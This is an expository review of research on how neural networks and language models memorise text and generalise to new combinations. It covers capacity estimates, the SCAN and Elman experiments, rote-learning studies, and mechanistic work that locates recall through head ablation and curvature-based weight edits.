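Repetition and position do not fully determine what a network memorises, or when. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, through many passes over mixed collections of data. The networks memorised each part of a collection in a distinct burst rather than steadily, and the bursts came in a consistent order. Recency alone did not determine which sequences they remembered. Panwar and colleagues infer that each part had its own underlying patterns, and that the networks learned the easier patterns first. The easier patterns also tended to help on unseen data,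 while the more complex ones did not.

Larger networks usually memorise sooner than smaller ones, but on data with weak or no patterns they sometimes memorised later. Panwar and colleagues call this "overthinking".

Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a setting where random sequences are easier to memorise than natural text, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' usual result. The thesis argues that memorisation speed depends on how hard it is to find the cue that identifies a sequence. The network memorises a sequence quickly if one token in a fixed place determines what comes next, and more slowly if it must combine several tokens scattered through the opening. On artificial data, the number of tokens the network had to combine predicted the order in which it memorised sequences. Similar changes to the cues in natural language had no detectable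 effect, perhaps because ordinary text contains so many redundant cues.

This idea fits the position effect in the planted books, whose first tokens were a fixed cue in a fixed place. It may also explain part of the conflict over random text. A few tokens are enough to identify a random sequence, but a model already trained on English can predict much of an English passage, so it has less to store.

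### How many bits a network can hold

Measuring how much a network has stored about particular texts requires subtracting what it could have predicted without seeing them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, do this through compression. A model that gives a text probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction gives a shorter code. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger one trained on much more text. The memorised information is the number of bits saved by encoding the texts with both models instead of the reference alone.

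If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits about the passage. If the trained model needs 210 bits, more than the reference, the count is zero. Morris and colleagues use the example of a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can calculate it will produce the number whether or not it saw that text, and their method aims not to count this as memorisation.

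To measure the most a network can memorise, researchers trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The models memorised small collections completely. With larger collections, the number of memorised bits stopped rising at a level that depended on the size of the model. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

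Across sixteen model shapes, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Morris and colleagues summarise the result as about 3.6 bits per weight. This is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the information.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites about 2 bits per weight from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li with invented facts, and puts the likely range at 2 to 4. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied Morris and colleagues' approach to small transformers that had to learn one random label for each short input, and got 0.785 bits per weight. Part of the gap may come from the task, because a single label carries only a few bits and the network also has to use capacity to tell the inputs apart. The figure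 of 3.6 is best taken as the capacity of one kind of network for long random sequences, not as a universal constant.

### What a play costs

These figures give a rough estimate of the capacity needed to memorise a play. If the play has 40,000 tokens (about 30,000 words), and a model that has learned English well predicts it at an average of 3 bits per token, storing the exact text takes 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 bits beyond what the model has already learned. At 3.6 bits per weight, that requires about 33,000 weights.

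If a better model predicts the same play at 2 bits per token, it needs only 80,000 bits, or about 22,000 weights. Better general prediction reduces the storage needed for exact recall, which is one reason to expect Huang and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints memorise more after seeing a text the same number of times. This also fits their result for text seen only once. If the model needed about 4 bits to store a token of ordinary text and about 10 to store a token of shuffled text, then 12 ordinary tokens and 5 shuffled ones would both take roughly 50 bits.

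The general knowledge of English behind the better predictions also takes up weights. But the model stores that knowledge once and uses it on every text, whereas the 33,000 weights' worth of detail helps with only one play.

At the lowest capacity estimate, 0.785 bits per weight, storing the play at 3 bits per token would take about 153,000 weights, which is only one in 8,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B. Greedy decoding might need fewer weights, since it doesn't require near-certainty.

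### When the network is full

Morris and colleagues found a second stage when they trained on real web text with all duplicates removed. They trained models of many sizes on collections of many sizes. With small collections, the models memorised individual passages and did poorly on new ones. Performance on new text got worse as the collection approached the model's capacity. Once the collection exceeded that capacity, performance on new text improved quickly and the amount memorised about each passage fell. One explanation they mention is that a network without room to store each passage separately has to save space by sharing information between passages.

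The models trained on the largest collections completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. So for text without repeats, the little recitation that remained was good prediction rather than recall. This is compatible with the long recitations in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the planted books occurred many times.

A network can generalise even when it has room to memorise. Song and Ye trained small transformers on a kind of division with whole-number remainders, where the network can either learn the rule or memorise a table of answers. Some networks with ample capacity for the table learned the rule straight away. Larger ones memorised the training answers first and learned the rule later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

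Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. They measured how long each network took to memorise random answers with the same total information, and found that the time depended mainly on the fraction *f* of its capacity that the data would fill. It was about 12 × e^(11.1*f*) passes through the data, which is 37 passes at *f* = 0.1 and about 3,100 at *f* = 0.5. A big network therefore memorises quickly, while a small one learns the rule first. The network size at which the two times were equal roughly predicted the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

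In a language model trained on far more text than it can store, the two processes overlap. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tested earlier checkpoints of Pythia models on passages that the finished models could recite. The models already predicted these passages unusually well before 1% of training was over. By 10,000 steps, the 1-billion-weight model's top guess was right for more than 80% of their tokens, almost double the share for comparable passages that it never memorised. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same point.

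### A text that arrives late

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a network that has finished most of its training can memorise new text without losing its general language ability. They trained a model that already knew English on new passages mixed in among ordinary text, with each passage making up no more than one in every 10,000 examples. After seeing a 256-token passage 20 to 40 times, the model could reproduce recognisable stretches of it. Longer texts need more repetition. Xu and colleagues' largest model, which saw its books throughout training, reproduced 5,000 tokens perfectly for only 2 of 500 passages after seeing them 16 times.

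The network does not retain what it learns this way without further repetition. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights, showing them the planted texts during only one part of training. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter did not recall them at the end of training. A model that saw them only in the last quarter recalled more than one that saw them equally often but throughout training. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports the same bias toward recent text in OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion weights. Text from the final phase was much easier to extract than earlier text, although the model had seen it fewer times. Forgetting may be less complete than it looks, since Xu and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to the weights brought back complex sequences that a model had seen only once.

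An analysis of the Pythia checkpoints suggests why repetition is needed. For each passage, Eichin and colleagues calculated the direction in which the weights would have to move to predict it better, and compared that with the direction in which training on other text moved them. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative score means opposed. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in training, the score was negative from early on and kept falling. Training on other text continually weakened the model's recall of these passages, and each new copy restored it. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, the score stayed near zero, so training on other text had little effect on them. The sample was small, with 32 passages of each kind, and the researchers simulated the updates from saved checkpoints.

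If other training tends to undo a recited passage, then training on the passage should tend to undo other things slightly. When the passage is mixed with plenty of ordinary text, the harm is too small to notice, as in Wei and colleagues' comparison. If a finished model were trained on a new play alone, no ordinary text would correct the harm, and catastrophic interference predicts that the model's general ability would suffer. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ran that experiment, so it is still unknown how many passes the model would need to memorize the whole play, or how much of its English it would lose on the way.

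## Tests on combinations held out of training

Researchers use planted texts to measure exact recall. To test whether a network can also generate new sequences, they train it on some combinations of a set of parts and test it on the others. Every part occurs in training, so a network that has learned the parts and how they combine should get the new combinations right, while one that has only stored its training examples should fail.

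The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. Suppose a network learns that "walk" means WALK, "walk twice" means WALK WALK and "jump" means JUMP. It is then tested on "jump twice", for which the correct answer is JUMP JUMP. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that people who understand the first three commands must also understand the fourth, and that neural networks don't guarantee this because they only learn associations.

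### Early networks and new word pairs

Before SCAN, researchers tested this claim with simple recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and feed their own internal activity back in with the next word, so they keep some information about earlier words. Elman trained one to predict the next word in an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences (*Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, 1998). In the 1,000 training sentences, "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object.

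After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network's predictions followed the counts in the data. Given "the girl talks to", it strongly predicted a word for a person, but not "boy". After 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" there too. In training, "boy" had occurred with verbs such as "eat" and "give", like other words for people, and never with "terrify" or "chase", which took only animals as subjects. The network had therefore developed similar internal patterns for "boy", "girl" and "Sue", and what it had learned about "girl" and "Sue" as objects carried over to "boy".

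With much more training on the same sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Because "boy" was a common word, its continued absence from that position became evidence that it didn't belong there. Elman also trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on collections of 20 to 5,000 sentences. The networks with larger collections learned the grammar better, although they saw each sentence fewer times. Recall of a planted text, by contrast, depends on repetition.

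Six years later van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, reported that the same type of network failed on new combinations of familiar words. They divided eight nouns and eight verbs into four groups and trained the networks only on sentences in which all the nouns and verbs came from the same group, such as "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat". They then tested sentences that mixed groups, such as "dog sees cat", in which each word was in a position it had occupied in training.

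The researchers measured how much of a network's output went to words of the wrong grammatical category. The share was 6% on training sentences, 25% on sentences that mixed two groups and 31% on sentences that mixed four. On mixed sentences, the networks predicted about as well as they did after a random string of words, so they were relying mostly on which words usually followed which others. In a further experiment, the training sentences linked the groups. The networks learned "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat", "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl", but still failed on "boy hears girl".

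### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test more powerful recurrent networks, of the kind then used for machine translation. The paper compared 180 designs, all trained with the usual gradient descent. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the others right. Training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, was enough to reach an average of 93%.

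That result is less impressive than it looks. Only 102 of the commands contain neither "and" nor "after", and each of the other 20,808 joins two of those 102. Even a small random sample includes nearly all of the 102 several times, so the network mainly has to join familiar halves.

The test with "jump" is stricter. The training set contained every command that used only the other verbs, plus the command "jump" by itself, which made up about a tenth of the examples. The best design got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%. The scores differ because the action for "turn left" also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

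Lake and Baroni also compared the networks' internal patterns. The pattern for "run" was close to that for "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest pattern to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network didn't treat "jump" like the other verbs because nothing in training had required it to. When the researchers added 8 different longer commands with "jump" to the training set, the score on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%. It was 77.8% with 16 added commands and 88.4% with 32.

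A small translation experiment by Lake and Baroni separates the effects of repetition and variety more clearly. They added the sentence "I am daxy", with its French translation, 1,000 times to a set of 10,000 English–French pairs. The trained network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

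*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that some very simple models do well on SCAN without composing anything, so a high score is weak evidence of composition. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which Lake, Baroni and a colleague held out new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks still did not generalise systematically. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better, but no rule explained their mistakes.

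### Changing the training episodes

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many small languages with similar rules, and they did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and still trained it by gradient descent, changing only the training material.

Each training episode used a new miniature language. The input contained a few commands with their answers, called study examples, followed by a command to carry out. A word could mean red in one episode and something else in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights did not help. To reduce its loss over 100,000 episodes, the network had to work out each word's meaning from the study examples and combine the meanings. The weights stayed fixed during testing.

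The researchers gave 25 people and the network the same test. In one version of the test's language, "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one. "Fep" makes the previous colour appear three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. After 14 study examples, people answered 80.7% of new commands correctly. The network averaged 82.4% when it drew answers at random from its probabilities, and the best of ten trained copies got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. The two averages are close partly because the researchers mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

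The SCAN experiments used a simpler method that swapped the meanings of words of the same type between episodes. The table gives error rates on new combinations. COGS is a similar test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas.

| Test | Ordinary training | Changing episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new commands with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
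| SCAN, new commands with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Both columns come from the same transformer design, so a more modern architecture did not solve the "jump" problem by itself. The swaps solved it, and they supplied evidence, missing from the 2017 training data, that "jump" belongs to the same class as "walk". Somebody had to know which words to swap, so the result is less general than the paper's title suggests.

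The trained network learns new words from its input without any change to its weights, and one could call this a second learning process. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* studies both processes in one network. After training on many different tasks, the network correctly handled colour–animal combinations missing from the examples in its input. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind came in a block than when they were interleaved. Learning in the weights needs interleaved examples, as the lion and the antelope showed. But gradient descent produced the ability to learn from the input, so this second process does not need a second learning rule for the weights. The new word's meaning is stored in the input instead of the weights.

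### More data or more varied data

Training on thousands of invented languages is an unusual remedy that large models don't get. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested whether making a plain network larger and giving it more data is enough for it to generalise. They used fully connected networks, one of the oldest designs. Each task combined a few components from a fixed list, and the network had to compute the result for given inputs. With three components from a list of 16, the networks predicted 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations that were not in their training data. This held for six ways of specifying the task, including giving only a few worked examples.

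As the number of possible tasks grew, the number needed in training grew more slowly. One reason this is possible, as Redhardt and colleagues proved, is that a network can approximate every task in the family with a number of units proportional to the number of components. A table of all combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so when there are enough of them, the general solution is far smaller than the memorised one. It is not known whether gradient descent always finds the general solution.

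The choice of training combinations mattered as much as their number. The networks failed when a component never appeared in training, did worse when some components were rare, and failed when the components fell into groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues proved that in the last case several different rules can produce the same training data, so no learner could tell which one is right. Van der Velde and colleagues' first experiment used four such groups of nouns and verbs. Its training sentences fit a language in which boys see and hear but never chase. The proof covers a different kind of task and doesn't explain the failure in the later experiment, where the groups did mix, but it weakens the first failure as evidence against neural networks.

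Other studies agree that a larger network or more data is not enough on its own. *COGITAO* (2025) trained networks with 1, 5 and 25 million weights on the same number of visual puzzles and found no significant gain on new combinations of operations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and variety of image data separately and found that variety helped, rather than amount. Training on more combinations made their models represent an image more like a sum of separate concepts, such as a shape plus a colour. They proved that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but made many errors.

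*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much data models needed to learn tasks with two or three chained steps. The amount grew with the number of distinct tokens raised to a power between 2.1 and 2.6, so doubling the number of tokens took four to six times as much data. The power was about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. The tokens in these tasks are arbitrary symbols, whereas English words share many contexts, which is what allowed Elman's network to use "boy" in a new position.

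### New uses of familiar constructions

Researchers can't hold combinations out of a commercial model's training data, but they can choose combinations that are unlikely to be in it. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) did this with constructions, which are grammatical patterns that carry a meaning whatever words fill them. "I brushed my hair smooth" has the same pattern as "I made my hair smooth", with a less usual verb. A reader who knows the pattern will agree that the brushing made the hair smooth. On 435 items of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 and people both scored 90%.

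A second set of 99 items used sentences of the same form with a different meaning. For example, "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" does not mean that the burying made the scholars alive. GPT-4o fell to 58% and o1 to 46%, compared with 83% for people. Giving GPT-4o three solved examples didn't help. The human figures measure agreement among the researchers who annotated the items, which probably overstates somewhat how well people do. The second set is also small. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

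In the second set, GPT-4o applied a common pattern too widely, like a child who says "goed", which one would not expect from a model that can only repeat stored text. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same imbalance in tests with both familiar and invented words. The models extended known constructions to new words, but did not infer from a form's absence that they should avoid it. For example, English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice". Elman's small network did learn to respect such a gap, after long training on a tiny language. Models also learn some subtle patterns. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that they learn the meaning of constructions like "let alone" as well as their form.

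Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested several models on output further from ordinary text. They described fictional languages to them in plain English, without examples, with rules that made the correct output unlike normal writing. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. A Llama model trained only to predict the next token also moved toward the correct output, but less strongly than the others. These early results cover only part of a larger set of rules, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that models only join memorised pieces, because there would be few suitable pieces to join.

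### Memorising first and generalising later

All these tests are designed to rule out memorisation. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, instead made models memorise facts and then tested whether the models could use them. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. In the first phase, a model trained on lines like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The token [X] stood for the relation but had no meaning of its own, so nothing in these lines indicated that Cody Ross was Gene Finley's mother.

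In the second phase, the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested it on the remaining pairs with reworded questions. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has about 1.5 billion weights. After 20 passes through the rote lines, it answered 36% of the reworded questions correctly. After one further pass through questions about 50 pairs, all with the same wording, it answered 76% correctly. Training on two wordings raised this to 93%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, improved in the same way.

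More rote training improved later generalisation. The table shows results for one relation, between a book and its author, after one pass through 50 questions.

| Passes through the rote lines | Correct when given the [X] cue | Correct on the trained question | Correct on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

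After 20 rote passes, training for eight passes on a single question about one pair was enough for the model to score 76% on new wordings. The second phase seems to attach a known meaning to [X]. The model's internal pattern for [X] moved closer to its patterns for questions about the same relation, but not to those for unrelated questions. The same pairs can also take on a second meaning. When the researchers trained a model on 50 sentences saying that one member of a pair was abusing the other, it extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs while still answering the original questions correctly.

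This is good evidence against the idea that rote storage blocks generalisation. The same weights stored the pairs in both phases, gradient descent did all the training, and the best-memorised facts were the most usable. However, the model had a large advantage over Lake and Baroni's translation network. It had already learned what a mother is and how people ask about one, so it only had to connect that knowledge to [X]. Models that memorised the pairs without the cue could not generalise. The [X] lines are also unlike a page of a play learned word for word, because they come already divided into a person, a relation and another person.

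### Whether any failure needed another learning rule

Networks can fit the same training data with different weights and disagree about every new case, as the networks that memorised the same random labels did. The weights a network reaches depend on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. In the case of "jump", changing the data was enough to change the result. Van der Velde and colleagues argued that a better learning algorithm could not have changed their result, but this doesn't follow from their networks having learned the training sentences almost perfectly.

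Networks have had more trouble with longer sequences. In 2017 Lake and Baroni trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best design scored 20.8%. Part of the problem was stopping at the right point, because the score rose to 60.2% when the program forced the network to produce the right number of actions. Their 2023 method still failed on every item of this test, and on COGS sentences with new structures. When the miniature languages required answers longer than the study examples, the 2023 network answered 77.8% correctly and people answered 72.5% correctly, but those answers were no longer than ones the network had practised in training. The limit therefore seems to depend on what the network had practised, though none of these studies has shown that more practice would solve the SCAN version.

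The other weak results come from tests on facts stored in the weights. Wu and colleagues had a model memorise who each person's mother was, then trained it on the reverse question, "Who is the child of Y?", for some of the pairs. It answered 26% of the reverse questions about the remaining pairs correctly. On questions that chained two memorised facts, such as a person's mother and the mother's university, it scored 36%, up from 14% without rote training. The same model scored 100% on reversal and 95% on chaining when the facts were in the prompt.

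These experiments all used gradient descent, so they can't show whether another learning rule would reverse or chain stored facts better. The prompt results show that the model could already reverse and chain facts. It lacked access to the facts in a usable form, which a store outside the weights supplied without a new learning rule.

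## Where recall sits inside a trained network

A network trained with one learning rule could still develop separate parts for recall, and researchers have looked for such parts in trained language models.

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, several attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's activity separately. Text enters at the lowest layer and the prediction comes out of the highest. Recall could depend on particular layers, heads, or units in the feed-forward blocks. Researchers usually call these units neurons.

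### Tracing and removing

Huang and colleagues traced recited words by swapping in a model's internal activity from other text. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes such swaps in both directions, to stop a model from reciting and to make it recite. A set of connections that can do both is a good candidate for the part of the network responsible for recall. The method needs matched pairs of texts, one that triggers recitation and one that doesn't, and these are hard to construct for free-flowing prose.

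A more drastic test is to set some weights to zero and see which abilities the model loses. The results can mislead, because a few errors are enough to spoil a recitation. A model that picks the right token 95% of the time gets 32 in a row right only 19% of the time, so slight damage almost anywhere can stop recitation while the model's ordinary writing still looks fine. Weights can also be necessary for recall without storing any text, if every recitation passes through them.

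### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can reproduce some texts exactly without having stored them. The usual test gives a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counts the passage as memorised if greedy decoding produces the next 32 without a mistake. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models could complete in this way into three types.

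Recitation covers passages with more than five copies in the training text, such as software licences, liturgy and standard web page text. Reconstruction covers passages with an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list or a repeated word, which a model could continue without having seen them. Recollection covers the remaining passages, which were rare in training and follow no simple pattern.

Most memorised passages in every model were recitation. The share of recollection grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction barely increased, since even the smallest models could continue a number pattern.

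To check whether the types differed in more than name, Prashanth and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict which passages would be memorised. Three models, one for each type, did better overall than a single model for all passages, though they were weak on recollection. Extra copies made a rare passage more likely to be memorised but hardly mattered beyond five. An unpredictable opening also made memorisation more likely, except for reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues explain that such an opening often has only one continuation, so it identifies the passage.

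The recollected passages are a little suspicious, however, because many were legal or religious texts, which are probably common on the web. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that these were slight variants of common texts, with a different translation or section number.

### Guess or recall

If the three types depend on different mechanisms, the model's internal activity should differ between them. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) tested this in *Guess or Recall?* on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights. For each 64-token passage, they recorded how strongly each token attended to every earlier one, which gave a grid of numbers for each layer. They then trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's type from these grids. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most passages of a type and is usually right when it names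 that type.

When the classifiers sorted passages into the original three types plus a group that the models had not memorised, their lowest F1 score was 64.7%, for recollection. They labelled 18% of the recollected passages as reconstruction and 9% as recitation.

Dentan and colleagues then compared 54 ways of sorting the passages. The best used only two types of memorised text, and its lowest F1 score was 89.0%. The first type, "guess", covers obvious patterns and any passage whose continuation largely repeats its opening, such as a list of similar file paths from a computer program, which the older scheme had counted as recollection. The second, "recall", covers all other memorised passages, however many copies there were. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorising a text from a few exposures may be an illusion, as Huang and colleagues' inspection of such cases had also suggested.

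The models relied on different layers for guesses and for recall. For guesses, the most informative attention patterns were in the low layers and linked the continuation to matching places in the opening. For recall, they were in the highest layers and linked each token to the few just before it. The models relied more on the middle layers for passages they had not memorised.

This could explain why Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, could reduce recitation while preserving general abilities by bypassing attention in the deeper layers. It could also explain why an earlier study found a low-layer head closely associated with memorisation. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of that study's texts were computer code, which is full of predictable repetition.

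That explanation doesn't cover everything, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages from their Pythia experiments and still found that the lowest layers contributed most to memorisation. Dentan and colleagues inferred which layers mattered from what their classifiers relied on, without changing the language model, and they ignored the feed-forward blocks.

Even if the model retrieves recited and recollected texts in the same way, as their shared attention pattern suggests, they may differ in how well they survive training. In Eichin and colleagues' analysis, forgetting affected much-repeated passages but hardly touched rare ones, and it took place mostly in the lowest layers.

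### Switching off parts of a model

In the newest removal test, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave each attention head in a model a switch. They trained the switches, but not the weights, to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, this turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of passages that the model could complete for 32 tokens then fell from 5,540 to 473. Its uncertainty about the next token of Wikipedia text fell slightly, from the equivalent of 10.1 equally likely options to 9.2.

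Switching off 729 heads at random left even fewer recitable passages (330), but it also raised the uncertainty to 147 options, so a drop in recitation means little by itself.

The carefully chosen switches had a more selective effect. In memorised passages, the model's first choice was typically about 2,200 times as likely as its second before the heads were removed, and about 50 times as likely afterwards. In other passages, the ratio fell only from about 8 to 6. Heads that were not essential to ordinary prediction therefore helped produce the near-certainty needed for recitation.

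When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on another test, a different set of heads turned off and recitation again fell sharply. They infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads rather than held in a separate module. They tested the models' remaining ability only on the kind of text that had guided the switches' training, so any harm to other abilities is unknown.

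Eichin and colleagues instead zeroed as few weights as possible. They ranked the weights of a 1-billion-weight Pythia model by how much each had contributed to learning 64 memorised passages. Zeroing the top 0.002% stopped the model from reciting any of those passages and hardly affected its predictions for comparison texts. In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling one well-chosen attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

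This is strong evidence that recall can depend on a small part of a network, but weaker evidence that the part stores the texts. The same analysis found that learning about the memorised passages was spread through the model and strongest in the feed-forward blocks, whereas most of the weights whose removal stopped recall were in the attention heads. Heads that start or direct retrieval without storing the texts would produce this result. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that Chang and colleagues could find neurons linked to one memorised text, but that removing them often damaged recall of others.

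### Weights that serve one text and weights that serve many

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted combinations of weights by how many texts depend on them, rather than looking for a particular place in the network. They measured this by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a particular direction.

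The loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights ruins the exact wording. But each passage depends on its own direction in weight space. Suppose a model has 1,000 training texts, and one direction matters only to a single memorised passage, for which the curvature is 100. The average curvature in that direction over all the texts is 0.1. A direction that every text uses, with a curvature of 1, still averages 1. So directions that serve particular texts look flat in the average compared with those that serve many texts.

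Merullo and colleagues couldn't compute the curvature exactly because the number of values to compute grows with the square of the number of weights. They approximated it for one weight matrix at a time, using about 20 million tokens of text to measure which patterns of activity usually enter the matrix and which changes in its output affect the loss most. They used these measurements to divide the matrix into components that each link one input pattern to one output pattern. A component has low curvature if its input pattern is weak or rare, or if changing its output barely affects the loss.

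Researchers edited the feed-forward blocks in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. They kept the components with the highest curvature, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. Before the edit, the model could recite the next 48 tokens of 99.9% of a set of memorised passages when given a 64-token opening. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4%, and only 8.8% of its continuations were even three-quarters correct.

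The edit also reduced recall of texts that were not used to design it. Exact recall of famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method used examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. It did about as well on passages like those examples, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit therefore seems to affect something that memorised texts have in common. However, it also raised the model's uncertainty on ordinary text, from the equivalent of choosing among 19.0 options to 22.8.

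It may be possible to find these components without measuring curvature. A simpler edit that removed the components contributing least to a matrix's size reduced recitation in this model almost as well as the curvature-based edit, but it did clearly worse on the quotations in a model with 1 billion weights.

### What the edited model could still do

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited model a range of other tests. The table shows how much of its original score it kept.

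| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find and use a fact in its prompt, so its lower score on questions that didn't supply the fact came mostly from losing facts stored in its weights. The loss was greatest for rare facts. The model did nearly as well as before on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

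The edit did narrow damage to the model's mathematical ability. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160, in the same words as the original model, but then added the three numbers to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection stayed at about 26%.

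Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic errors. The model may have memorised many sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either would have low curvature. The edit therefore separates what the model uses for many texts from what it uses for few, rather than memorised text from everything else. Recitation is at the "few texts" end of that scale, and rare facts and sums are partway along it.

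The result was cleaner in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its photographs, much like the car labels in Farné and colleagues' experiment. After a similar edit, the share of those photographs given their assigned random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned what the mislabelled photographs showed, but the memorized labels had been overriding that knowledge.

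### Neurons set aside for particular texts

Memorized natural text is harder to remove from a network than memorized random strings. *Memorization Sinks* showed this in small models trained on 20,000 children's stories and 100 more that appeared 128 times each. In one version, the repeated material was random strings of tokens attached to stories. Removing selected neurons erased these strings and harmed general prediction less than it did when the repeated material was ordinary stories, which share their vocabulary and grammar with the rest of the training text.

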